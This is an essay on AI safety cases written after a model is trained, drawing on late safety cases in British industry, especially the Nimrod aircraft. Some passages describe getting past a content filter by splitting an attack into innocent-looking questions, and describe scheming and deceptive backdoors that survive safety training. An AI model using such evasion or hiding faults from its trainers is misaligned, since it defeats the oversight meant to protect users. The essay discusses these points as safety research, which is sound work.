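# Safety cases written after the AI system is built

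## What a safety case is and what makes one late

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal start of the practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Interest among AI researchers grew from 2024, and the companies that train the most capable models, including Anthropic and OpenAI, now publish documents that serve some of the same purposes. Most of these documents come out after training ends, so a reader may be unable to tell whether the safety argument helped the company decide to release the model or was written to accompany a release that was going ahead anyway.

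### Safety cases and the documents around them

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective is what must be true for the system to count as safe enough. The argument explains why the objective has been met, the evidence supports the argument, and the scope states the conditions under which all of this holds. The developer has to overturn a starting assumption that the system is unsafe. Even a long list of good practices won't do that, because "we tested the model with the best available methods" describes what the company did without showing that the model is safe. Usually the developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company checks it, and decision-makers such as a board of directors or a regulator read it before a major go/no-go decision.

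A system card is looser than a safety case. It is a developer's published report on a model's abilities, risks, tests and safeguards, and some companies call it a model card. It can include reasoning and decisions, but it doesn't have to tie its findings together into one argument that the release is safe. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, is a typical example. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. The company held that judgment "with some uncertainty" and kept the previous model's biological safeguards. The readers of system cards are mostly outsiders, including customers, journalists and critics. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026),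 by the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra, reports that researchers at rival companies also read them to see how others handle the same practical problems.

A risk report estimates how much risk a model poses, and may conclude that the risk is considerable. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes one every three to six months, whether or not a new model is coming out. Staff experts draft the report. The chief executive and a designated safety officer approve it, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, normally receive it afterward. They must approve it themselves only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that other companies' models already pose much of the risk. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), notes that these reports go further than system cards because they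 cover overall risk and the company's reasons for continuing. In form they can come close to a safety case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lays out eight numbered claims about misalignment (models pursuing goals their makers did not intend), two of them with sub-claims. But Anthropic undertakes to explain at the end whether the benefits justify the risks, and a company can conclude that they do even for a model it considers dangerous.

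The frontier safety framework underlies all of these. It is a company's published policy on which dangerous abilities trigger which safeguards, and it applies to every frontier model the company builds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organisation that evaluates AI models, finds that these policies share features such as a testing schedule and conditions for halting development. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts abilities into tiers of risk and commits the company to recording why it accepts a given model's risk and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. OpenAI wrote it partly to satisfy Californian and European rules. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an older policy that remains in force alongside it, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations,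 and a board committee oversees the result.

Buhl and colleagues argue that a safety case requires more than compliance with a framework, because a developer who shows that a model stayed below the company's threshold still has to show that models below the threshold are safe.

### Claims, argument and evidence

In an invented example, a company wants to sell its coding model, Heron, over the internet. Heron is good enough at finding software flaws to help an amateur break into a hospital's network, so the company puts a filter between the model and its customers. The top claim of the safety case is that Heron, when offered through the company's own servers with the filter on, will not give an amateur meaningful help with such a break-in.

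Two sub-claims support this. The first is that the filter stops people who ask Heron for an attack from getting one. To test it, the company pays thirty people to spend two weeks trying to get a working attack past the filter, and counts the sub-claim as supported if none of them succeeds. The second is that nobody outside the company can reach Heron without passing through the filter. To test that, the company gives an outside security firm three weeks to steal the model or find a way to reach it that bypasses the filter.

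The results of those two tests are the evidence. The argument, which connects them to the top claim, is that an amateur can get Heron's help only by going through the filter or around it, so if both ways are blocked, the amateur gets no help.

This argument can fail in two ways. The evidence for the filter may be weak, because the thirty testers may have been less patient than a real attacker, who might break one attack into forty innocent-looking questions. Or both sub-claims may be true and the argument may still fail because it overlooks a route. Suppose a security consultant uses Heron for legitimate work and publishes the attack code it produced, and an amateur picks up that code. The amateur never asked Heron for anything and never went around the filter. More testing of the filter would not have revealed this route, because finding it required someone to question the assumption that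 every attacker must go either through the filter or around it.

The scope matters just as much. Heron's case covers paying customers and a working filter, but not the company's own programmers, who use the model without one. A scope can also expire. In an illustrative sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the developer must write a new case once the model has improved beyond a stated margin, which includes a year's expected gains from better prompting and supporting software. The objective in the same sketch is to keep the chance of the system causing an event with a thousand or more deaths below one in ten million per year.

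### The dates that matter

Six dates in a model's life bear on whether a safety document could have made a difference. On 1 February, the company settles Heron's design. It will train the model on a large collection of attack code, because this makes Heron better at repairing software, and rely on a filter to deal with the danger. Training ends on 30 April. Internal deployment, meaning use by the company's own staff and systems, starts on 6 May. The directors decide on 10 June to release the model, and customers get it on 17 June. The sixth date, when the safety document is published, could fall almost anywhere.

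OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, but these stages can overlap, because a company can use an intermediate version internally while training continues. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) treats starting that internal use as a separate decision. Under its proposal, a developer would file a digital fingerprint of each such version with an auditor, then use the version only for safety testing for a fixed number of days, ten at first and perhaps as many as ninety later.

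The UK's AI Security Institute warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge during development itself, which is a good reason to set early deadlines for safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) places the deadline before the end of training. The company wants structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so they are still more a goal than a current practice.

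The public record usually does not show when a company finished writing its safety case. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that it was publishing "the external-facing version" of a sabotage risk report it had prepared for Claude Opus 4.6. The wording implies an internal version, which may have been ready earlier. The publication date is only the latest day on which a company could have finished the published text.

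### Three kinds of lateness

A document is late for the design if the company began it after settling the choices that shaped the model. It is late for the decision if the people who approved the release did so before the document was ready. It is late for the public if it came out after the model. Here are four ways Heron's safety case might have come about.

| Heron's safety case | Begun | Finished | Published | Late for the design | Late for the decision | Late for the public |
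|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 4 May | 3 June | 17 June | Yes | No | No |
| Version B | 4 May | 3 June | 8 July | Yes | No | Yes |
| Version C | 11 June | 15 June | 17 June | Yes | Yes | No |
| Version D | 10 January | 3 June | 8 July | No | No | Yes |

Versions A and C are both published on launch day, so an outsider who knows only the release and publication dates cannot tell them apart. But the directors had version A for a week before they voted, while version C did not exist when they met. Version B looks worse than either because it was published three weeks late, yet the directors had it as early as version A. Prompt publication is valuable because it lets customers and critics see the reasoning when they start to use the model, but it is poor evidence of what the directors had read.

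A safety case can also come too late to influence the design. If the thirty testers beat the filter in late May, the company can still improve the filter, restrict who gets access or postpone the launch. But to take the attack code out of Heron's training data, it would have to train the model again, and by then few companies would want to. Only the people writing version D could have raised the matter while it was easy to fix. This is the main complaint that Feakins and colleagues make about AI safety cases. In established safety engineering, they write, a safety case is a through-life document, which engineers begin at the start of development and keep up to date until the system is retired. Aircraft engines are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and a test flight without a crash is only one part of the argument. AI safety cases, by contrast, have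 tended to justify a finished model.

Parts of the design are fixed at different times. Training data is fixed early, but a filter can change in the last week, so version A is too late for the training data but in good time for the filter. A safety case that is in time for the release can also be too late for earlier uses of the model. Heron's programmers had been using the unfiltered model for five weeks when the directors met, and none of the four versions covers that use.

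### Two hypotheses about a safety document

A reader can compare a published safety document against two hypotheses. Under the constraint hypothesis, some test result or reviewer objection would have led the company to delay the release, narrow it or change the model. Under the justification hypothesis, the company would have made the same decision whatever the document contained.

The word "could" carries a good deal of weight. Suppose Heron passes both tests and goes on sale on the planned day. Nothing changed, but that is what ought to happen when a model is safe, and it fits either hypothesis. The two come apart only over what the company would have done if, say, six of the thirty testers had got through. On the constraint hypothesis the launch slips or the filter gets stronger. On the justification hypothesis someone finds that the six attacks were unrealistic, or that six is an acceptable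 number, and Heron goes on sale on 17 June with a slightly different paragraph in its safety case. (A company can make this harder for itself by recording its pass mark before the tests begin.)

A late date can rule out the constraint hypothesis for one document and one decision, but an early date can't confirm it. Version C cannot have constrained the decision of 10 June, because it didn't exist yet. The test results might have, if the directors saw them on slides and would have acted on a bad result. Version C would then be a late account of a decision that the evidence did constrain. Version A was early enough to constrain the decision, but whether it did depends on how the directors would have treated bad news.

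The justification hypothesis also doesn't imply that the decision was wrong, since companies can make sound decisions and explain them afterwards. A late explanation is still useful for accountability and outside criticism. California's frontier AI law of 2025, SB 53, lets companies design their own risk management but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, this disclosure is meant to let government bodies check the companies' claims and to give lawmakers better evidence for later rules. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz went through Anthropic's system card for those models section by section, and in one heading accused the company of gaslighting its readers about a threat it had assessed. Such criticism comes too late to affect that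 release, but it can affect the next one.

How useful such documents are to outsiders depends on how precise they are, and Cotra finds the companies' present claims about losing control of AI too high-level to verify or disprove. But a later document has the benefit of hindsight. When Anthropic deploys certain models internally between two risk reports, its policy is to revisit those decisions in the next report and discuss whether they still look reasonable given what it has learned since.

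## What went wrong when other industries wrote the case last

Older industries have often failed to meet the through-life standard that Feakins and colleagues want AI companies to adopt. British companies and ministries have written safety cases for nuclear plants, oil platforms, railways and military aircraft, sometimes after the design was complete or the machine had been in service for decades. One late case covered the Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft. Fourteen people died when a Nimrod caught fire in 2006, and an independent review later made public who wrote the case, who approved it and who had not read it.

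### Why regulators wanted operators to make the argument

*Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (Habli and colleagues, 2021) traces safety cases to the nuclear industry of the 1950s, before the law required them. The Nuclear Installations Act of 1965 then set up a licensing system that required companies to produce safety cases at every phase. In most other British workplaces, as the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* recounts, the law still set out in detail what employers had to do. Regulators wrote separate rules for each industry or technology, usually after an accident, and could not keep up with new technology. A committee under Lord Robens began reviewing this system in 1970. Its review led to the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, which set goals and left employers to work out how to meet them. The Act did not require safety cases, but high-risk industries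 adopted them to show that they complied.

On 6 July 1988 an explosion and fires destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry led to the offshore safety case regulations of 1992. Cullen wanted the operator to use the safety case to demonstrate "to itself" that its activities were safe, and to treat it as part of a continuing dialogue with the regulator. The railways got their own regulations in 1994, but military aircraft had no similar requirement until September 2002.

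The companies behind these disasters had safety standards, but the safety engineer Tim Kelly writes in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (2003) that they had failed to show they had considered safety systematically and thoroughly. An operator that follows a construction code for pressure vessels can claim to be safe because it has met the regulator's requirements, even though nobody may have examined a danger the regulator never thought of. Under a safety case regime, the operator has to look for such dangers itself. Kelly adds in *Safety Cases* (2011) that developers know more about their products than regulators do, and that prescriptive rules often lack a stated rationale.

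This arrangement is weak because the company that knows most about the system also gains most from a favourable answer, and a regulator that knows less has to catch the company's mistakes. Whether the regulator catches them depends partly on how early it sees the argument.

### What each phase can still change

British defence standards of the 1990s addressed timing by requiring the safety case in stages. Kelly writes that the standard for military software required three versions.

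Engineers write the preliminary safety case once they have defined what the system must do, and usually before anyone has designed it in detail. They list the hazards they can foresee from a top-level sketch, estimate how serious each one is, and set out the safety argument they plan to make and the evidence they expect to have. Kelly's example is a new braking system for a car. Its engineers plan to argue that they have dealt with every hazard, that the brakes comply with the law and with safety standards, and that they are safer than existing brakes. Even an outline this brief is useful because it shows, for instance, that the engineers must choose which existing brakes to compare the new ones with before they can make the third argument. At this stage they can still change almost anything, including the requirements, and a regulator can object to the planned evidence before the company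 has paid for it.

The preliminary case can influence which system a customer buys. Under Ministry of Defence guidance, project teams should estimate the risks of each option at the concept stage, when little technical data exists, so that safety can guide the design. Nuclear regulators also review designs early. In the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *BWRX-300 GDA Step 2 Assessment Report*, an inspector assesses a reactor design by examining its claims and sub-claims and how the company proposes to develop the evidence for them.

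The interim safety case follows the initial design and the first validation work. It is meant to show that the safety requirements are in the specification. Engineers can no longer cheaply reconsider the whole concept, but they can still add a barrier or move a pipe while the design is on paper.

The operational safety case comes just before the system enters service and contains the complete evidence. If it reveals a problem, the operator has to delay the system, make an expensive modification or restrict how people use it. Restrictions can be effective, but people have to follow them for as long as the system runs.

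Some industries divide this last phase further. The operators of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had to present a new safety case before they first loaded fuel, another before they first generated power and a third before they sent power to the national grid.

### Kelly's account of leaving the case to the end

Before the phased method spread, companies commonly finished the design and the safety analysis and then wrote the safety case. Kelly describes three results.

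The first problem is redesign. A company discovers very late that it cannot make a satisfactory safety argument for its design, and in extreme cases developers have had to throw away a finished product and start again. Kelly's published example comes from British Nuclear Fuels, which planned a plant at its Sellafield site more or less independently of the safety case. The designers gave a firm proposal to the safety department, which found hazards so serious that it could not make a convincing case. The company redesigned the plant at great expense, again leaving the safety case until it had a firm proposal, and the new version had other serious problems. Only the third redesign, which included the safety case among the design requirements, produced an acceptable plant.

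Writing the case late was costly at Sellafield, but the case did constrain the company, which twice gave up a firm proposal because the argument for it failed. The company was also better placed than most, because the plant was still a proposal and the safety department was willing to say no.

The second result is a weaker argument, because someone who joins a project at the end has to defend the design as it stands. If fuel runs close to a hot pipe, an engineer involved from the start can ask for a wall between them and then argue that the fuel cannot reach the pipe. An engineer who arrives when the aircraft is finished may have to argue that the fuel is unlikely to leak. In Kelly's view, arguments from explicit design features are often more convincing than arguments from probabilities, and a late case tends to rely on probabilities.

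The third problem is that the reasons behind the design get lost. If engineers don't record why they chose a particular valve, the person who writes the safety case years later may miss a good argument for the system's safety, and someone who modifies the system may remove a feature without knowing what it was meant to prevent.

*Are Safety Cases Working?*, a 2008 article by Kelly that the Military Aviation Authority summarises in its manual, describes the options a company has when a thorough safety case, written after the design is final, reveals that the system is not safe enough. The company can redesign the system, which it may not be able to afford, or restrict how people use it, which makes it less useful. Or it can write what Kelly calls an "apologetic" safety case, assembling whatever evidence it has into the best argument it can manage. Such a case typically admits that something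 doesn't quite work as intended and then explains why this is acceptable. Every statement in it may be true, but its writers had to reach the same conclusion whatever they found, so the justification hypothesis describes it well.

The same article warns about "shelf-ware", a safety case that nobody opens again after the regulator accepts it. This can happen even when engineers write the case in good time. Operators who never look at a safety case won't notice when they start using the system outside its scope. Kelly also describes claims that make the situation sound tidier than it is. An author can write that the company has acceptably mitigated all identified hazards and cite the hazard log, where this may be much less clear.

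### The Nimrod safety case

Nimrod XV230, a maritime patrol aircraft derived from the Comet airliner, entered service with the RAF on 2 October 1969. On 2 September 2006, it caught fire during a mission over Afghanistan, shortly after refuelling in the air. In *Piper 25*, a speech on the 25th anniversary of Piper Alpha published by the Judiciary of England and Wales, the aviation lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave recalled that a Harrier pilot saw the aircraft explode six minutes after the first fire warning. All 14 people aboard died. The crew could not have put the fire out because it started in a part of the lower fuselage that they could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

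Haddon-Cave had led the independent inquiry into the loss and reported in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, attributes the loss to design flaws from three decades. In about 1969, the manufacturer fitted a duct that carried very hot air through a compartment next to a fuel tank. In about 1979, its successor company added an air-conditioning unit that drew on this duct, and in about 1989 it made permanent changes to let the aircraft refuel in flight. Most likely, a tank overflowed during refuelling in 2006, the fuel got into the compartment, and the duct ignited it. The overflow valve and the duct were both working as designed.

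The Ministry of Defence began the Nimrod's safety case in 2001, more than thirty years after the original design and about twelve years after the refuelling system. BAE Systems, which had inherited the manufacturer's business, carried out the first two phases. The ministry team responsible for the aircraft did the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in Hugh Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

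Most of the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years. Haddon-Cave calls this a general malaise that fatally undermined the work. The reasoning was also poor, because the aircraft and its use had changed between 1969 and 2001. The refuelling modification had a record of only about twelve years, and the RAF had been flying the Nimrod more intensively since the late 1990s. The Military Aviation Authority's list of earlier Nimrod losses also includes an aircraft that its crew ditched after a fire they could not put out. That fire had a different cause, but it should have made people less confident that long service had already revealed the serious dangers.

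Given that assumption, writing the safety case became a search through old documents for proof that the aircraft was safe. Several of the case's statements about the fuel system and the compartment involved in the fatal accident were wrong. The Military Aviation Authority's manual compares them with the facts.

| According to the safety case | On the aircraft |
|---|---|
| The compartment had a system to detect and suppress fire | It had neither |
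| Crews used the hot-air duct only when starting the engines | They routinely used it throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the surface of the duct cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places and was missing from some parts |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988, and by 2006 aircraft on operations had a leak every fortnight |

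A pilot and a mechanic could have corrected these statements without advanced analysis, the pilot by explaining when the duct was in use and the mechanic by describing the leaks. But the aircrew and engineers at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, had no part in the work. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) adds that very few of them knew the safety case existed. It was also extreme shelf-ware, since the only computer terminal with full access to it was in a BAE Systems office at Chadderton.

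BAE Systems did not finish its share. It left 40% of the hazards "open" (unresolved) and 30% "unclassified". Hazard H73, the danger of a catastrophic fire from the hot-air duct, was both. At handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that it had completed the task, and Haddon-Cave found that it deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open or unclassified. The ministry's team signed the work off without reading the reports carefully, and QinetiQ, which was supposed to provide an independent check, signed it off without reading any of them.

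The ministry's team then assessed the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "tolerable". In November 2004, the hot-air duct of another Nimrod, XV227, ruptured. Haddon-Cave thinks this should have served as a warning. The team completed the safety case four months later.

XV230 was lost about seventeen months later. The safety case came too late to influence the design or the decision to put the Nimrod into service, but it was in time to inform every later decision to keep flying. The ministry could have stopped using the duct in flight, restricted refuelling or grounded the fleet. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk, led the ministry to deal with it and so prevented the accident. Lateness alone therefore did not make the accident inevitable. It did more harm through its effect on the people writing the case, who knew the aircraft was flying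 every week and did not expect to find a reason to stop it.

Haddon-Cave used the phrase "paper safety" for a system that produces documents at the expense of real safety. The documents can make matters worse, because people who would otherwise worry about a fire in a compartment may be wrongly reassured when they read that a suppression system protects it. Feakins and colleagues use the same phrase for safety cases that merely rubber-stamp a conclusion, and warn that AI companies could fall into the habit of writing them.

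Like the Nimrod, the Tornado combat aircraft got its safety case after it entered service. The Ministry of Defence's *Tornado Safety Case Report* (2004) presents "initial safety cases" for the aircraft, written to meet the ministry's new requirements. An annex, *Tornado MAR Safety Case* (2004), describes its approach as "capturing and formalising the implicit safety cases" that the ministry deemed to exist on 29 April 2003. Careful engineers could still do good work from that starting point, and later changes to the Tornado's approved use did need an explicit safety case. But a team writing down an argument it believes already exists has less reason to ask whether the argument is good.

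### Whether safety cases prevent accidents

Buhl and colleagues recommend safety cases for AI but acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work. They cite Habli and colleagues on this point, and Habli is himself a safety case researcher, so both sources have reason to favour them. Given how little evidence there is, one disaster counts for more against safety cases than it would if they were known to prevent accidents reliably.

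It is hard to tell whether safety cases prevent disasters, mainly because disasters are rare. Suppose an industry has a major accident once every twenty years on average, and safety cases would halve that rate. If accidents are independent, the chance of having none in the next twenty years is about 37% without safety cases and 61% with them. Twenty years without an accident would therefore be only weak evidence that safety cases work. Thirty years of Nimrod flights were weak evidence about the risk of a rare fire for the same reason. Comparing the years before and after a new rule doesn't help much either. Regulators have tended to introduce safety cases after a disaster, when companies are likely to be making other improvements too. A period that starts just after a disaster would also probably look better than the one before it, even if nothing had changed.

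Secrecy also makes safety cases hard to study. *Are safety cases an impending crisis?*, an episode of The Safety of Work, a podcast by safety researchers, includes the remark that people share their safety case data only with those they have to. In 2003, Kelly found few practitioners willing to publicise what had gone wrong with their late cases. Successes are no easier to study, because when a safety case prevents an accident by leading an engineer to move a pipe, there is no inquiry to publish the paperwork.

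The remaining evidence is mostly professional opinion. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, and that Britain recognises them as good practice. Practitioners' opinions are worth something because they see cases that outsiders don't. But the people who write and review safety cases have an interest in finding them effective, and they may be poor judges of their own work. For example, QinetiQ and the ministry's team were satisfied with the Nimrod case despite its flaws.

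It is easier to find evidence that a safety case changed a design than evidence that it prevented an accident. At Sellafield, for example, a safety case stopped a bad proposal. But one plant is not enough to establish how often this happens, or whether a less formal review would have found the same hazards.

### The reply that Nimrod was a method badly applied

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases. He told a nuclear industry conference in 2017 that they were "invaluable" when used properly, and his review recommended that the ministry make them shorter, write them in-house and rename them "risk cases". Defenders of the method can say that Nimrod shows what happens when an organisation ignores it. Since 1996, the ministry's own standard had required that a safety case begin as early as possible, so that engineers could remove hazards while they still could. The Nimrod team also broke rules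 unrelated to timing. It didn't read the reports, involve the people who flew and repaired the aircraft, or appoint a proper independent auditor.

The organisation was also in poor condition. According to *The Nimrod Review*, the part of the ministry that supported aircraft in service was under pressure to cut its costs by 20% in five years, and a 1998 report had already warned of low staffing and declining experience. A different kind of document would probably not have fared much better there.

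The reply is convincing as an explanation of this one accident. The errors were plain, the people who could have corrected them were easy to find, and the fatal hazard was on the list. It is less convincing as a defence of safety cases in general, because the same faults keep turning up. Lord Cullen also led the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, and his 2001 report describes many of the faults Haddon-Cave later found in the armed forces. Rail companies had let safety cases become bureaucratic and written them mainly to comply with regulations. They relied on outside consultants, a practice that a senior railway inspector called "completely ineffective". Auditors followed paper trails, and a former inspector told the inquiry that they seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. The report was available to the ministry before the Nimrod handover meetings.

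The problem also continued after the Nimrod review, which led to the creation of the Military Aviation Authority, a new regulator for military flying. The authority's audits found that organisations still had a poor understanding of how to develop and use a good safety case, especially while buying an aircraft and bringing it into service. The researchers it commissioned to study the problem reported in October 2016, seven years after the review. In *Measurement + Control*, a 2013 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one supporter of the method argued that writing down the reasons for believing a system safe helps to counter confirmation bias. The same writer wished there were fewer retrospective cases to support Nancy Leveson, the method's best-known critic, and conceded that "that's not proper use of safety cases" was becoming a weaker defence.

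Kelly had set out most of his requirements for a safety case before the accident, and the Nimrod case visibly failed several of them in March 2005, when the aircraft was still flying. Anyone with access could have counted the open hazards or asked which mechanics had contributed. The defence that the method was misused can therefore be tested against a standard that mostly predates the accident. But the method is fragile because a company can follow the format of a safety case without anyone making these checks or being willing to act on them, which was QinetiQ's job on the Nimrod.

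Starting earlier also cannot be the whole answer for a system that already exists. Engineers designed the Nimrod long before the ministry required safety cases. The AAPWG, a British working group on ageing aircraft, points out that many aircraft entered service before engineers had an established technique for analysing zonal hazards. These are dangers that arise when separate systems share a space, such as fuel and a hot duct in one compartment. Later modifications can also invalidate any analysis the original designers did.

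For systems like these, Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid advised against trying to reconstruct the safety case that engineers should have written at the time. According to Haddon-Cave, they said that anyone writing a late case should look for hazards, ask whether the existing controls are good enough, and identify where the operator must do more. The writer should argue that the operator has the risks under control, not that the system is simply safe, and should start from the way people use the system now. At RAF Kinloss, that would have meant starting with the fuel leaks that the engineers were already repairing.

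## Finding the design decisions a safety case could still change

By 2001 nobody could undo the choices that had put a hot duct beside a fuel tank in the Nimrod. AI companies get more chances to change their designs, because they start work on another model soon after finishing the last. But the choices that shape any one model become fixed in a rough order, some of them months before there is a model to test.

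### Six points of decision

A company settles a model's architecture, its internal design, before training starts. One choice that affects safety is whether the model will reason in text that people can read. Feakins and colleagues mention designs that perform better but obscure the reasoning, and want managers to consider the danger before development begins. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) rated sixteen safety arguments for practicality, strength and usefulness with very powerful systems. An argument that depends on reading the model's reasoning was among the top three. A company that gives up readable reasoning for better performance may therefore lose one of its better arguments before anyone has started the safety case. If the safety case had been started earlier, its writers could have insisted on readable reasoning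 or a substitute for it, but once the model is built, the only full remedy is a new model.

The company can also filter hazardous material out of the training data, and a safety case could require it to measure how much the filter misses. Once the model has learned the material, the company has to retrain it from scratch or fall back on methods that suppress the knowledge.

Later training shapes the model's behaviour, for example by rewarding the kinds of answers that people prefer. The developer chooses what to reward, and risks teaching the model to look well behaved while pursuing something else, which researchers call scheming. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) outlines how a developer could address this in advance by listing the features of its training process that might encourage scheming, then testing most of them on weaker models, where scheming is easier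 to catch. OpenAI's plan to require safety documentation before a reinforcement learning run continues would apply at this stage.

Correcting behaviour with more training costs far less than starting again, but it may not work. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) recounts a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave deceptively when a particular trigger appeared, and found that the behaviour survived standard safety training. Adversarial training, which confronts a model with inputs designed to provoke the fault, taught the models to hide it better. The 2026 paper treats this as a lower bound on how hard it would be to remove deception that arises by accident, which goes too far because behaviour planted on purpose could be more stubborn. The experiment does show that a company can't assume it will be able to train away a fault after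 finding it.

With internal deployment, the company chooses which tasks its staff may give the model. The same scheming paper treats a setting where an AI agent can influence future AI systems as high-stakes. A safety case could require a model to pass certain tests before it works on its successor's training code. The company can withdraw the model's access in minutes, but then it has to find and check everything the model has already written, some of which may be in the next model.

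At release, the company decides who gets access and how. If it keeps the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on its own servers, it can later tighten a filter or withdraw the model, but it can't recall copies of weights it has published. A safety case for published weights would therefore need evidence that the model stays safe even after other people have trained its safeguards away.

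Updates reopen questions that seemed settled at release. A safety case could list the changes that would invalidate it, such as further training or access to new tools. The developer can usually restore an older version, but its customers may not be able to. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* that many organisations build products on models that another company maintains and may change without notice. A hospital, for example, could write a careful safety case for its own assistant and then find that the underlying model has changed since testing.

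### Filtering hazardous data

Training data is the clearest example of how early and late decisions differ. A company worried that its model will help people make biological weapons can remove the relevant texts before training, or it can train on everything and then teach the model to refuse dangerous requests.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared these approaches. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove material about biological threats. They then tried to undo the filtering by training the filtered models on the missing subject. The models resisted as many as 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text, more than ten times as much as existing safeguards added after training could resist. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated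 abilities. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for instance in search results.

The filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training. Based on computing power alone, a company should filter first if it sees more than a 1% chance that it would otherwise have to retrain the model. This comparison leaves out the value of any useful knowledge the filter removes. It also assumes the company would retrain. A company with a finished model and a launch date is more likely to keep the model and add safeguards, so deciding late may leave it with a weaker safeguard.

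A safety case begun before training could turn these findings into requirements. The company would define the material it wants to exclude, have specialists read a sample of what the filter let through, and train two small models, one with the filter and one without, before committing to the large run. The case would also record that search tools get around the filter, so that whoever plans the release knows to restrict or monitor them. The company would treat the result with some caution, because models of 6.9 billion parameters are small by current standards and a larger model might infer the missing facts from the remaining data.

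How much the early decision about filtering matters depends on how the company will release the model. If it publishes the weights, resistance to further training is vital, because anyone can try to put the knowledge back. That resistance matters less if outsiders can reach the model only through the company's servers and can't retrain it. The company therefore needs a fair idea of how it will release the model before deciding how heavily to filter, which is one reason to write down the intended release setting early.

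Filtering also suits some dangers better than others. Few customers of a general assistant need detailed knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous, but Heron's attack code helps it do the repair work its customers want. A safety case therefore could not simply require Heron's makers to leave the code out, but it could require them to train one small model with the code and one without, to measure how much the code improves repair ability.

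Feakins and colleagues also use biological and similar weapons as an example, but they quickly dismiss changing the training data, saying its scale makes it impossible to design the danger out completely. They turn instead to two methods applied after the main training run: human feedback and deliberative alignment, in which a model learns to reason about written safety rules before it answers. That filtering the data would be incomplete is a poor reason to skip it. By the paper's own standard, an engineer should try to remove a hazard before settling for ways to reduce its risk, and the results in *Deep Ignorance* suggest that even an imperfect filter is worth using.

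### What a clean test can establish

The same paper's comparison with aircraft engines illustrates a wider complaint, that developers call an AI system safe in its safety case because they could not find problems when they came to deploy it. Feakins and colleagues say no other safety-critical industry would accept testing at deployment without an account of the decisions that came before.

Suppose all thirty of Heron's testers fail to get an attack past the filter, their attempts are independent, and they are as skilled and patient as real attackers. If the true chance of success is *p*, the chance that all thirty fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 9.5%. A perfect result is compatible with nearly one attacker in ten getting through. To bring that limit below one in ten thousand by testing alone, the company would need about 30,000 attempts, all of them failures.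 No such test could come close to verifying the one-in-ten-million objective in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues.

Arguments from design can cover cases that testing can't. If Heron had never learned how hospital systems work, no prompt could draw that knowledge out of it, and an amateur would have to supply it. These arguments also need checking, because a design can be unsafe even when its designers had reasons for it, as the Nimrod's designers presumably did for their duct.

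Clymer, Buhl and their co-authors justify safety cases for AI partly by pointing to the industries that already use them. Feakins and colleagues also argue that if AI companies keep the name but drop the methods, those industries' experience no longer supports what the companies are doing. The point is fair, but there is little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents even in those industries, so their experience never offered strong support.

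### What the criticised papers say about timing

The criticism fits Clymer and colleagues best. They define a safety case in terms of the chance of a catastrophe during a "deployment window", the period in which the system operates in a given setting. Their procedure starts with the developer describing the system it wants to deploy. They say they focus on deployment decisions and that their framework could be adapted to decisions about whether to continue training, but they don't work out how.

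Even so, their window covers internal deployment as well as public launch. Internal deployment includes using a powerful model to automate AI research or testing it in a less secure environment than before. To extend the window, the developer would need a fresh assessment. In the meantime, auditors would keep investigating and could revoke a certificate. Everything before the window opens is neglected.

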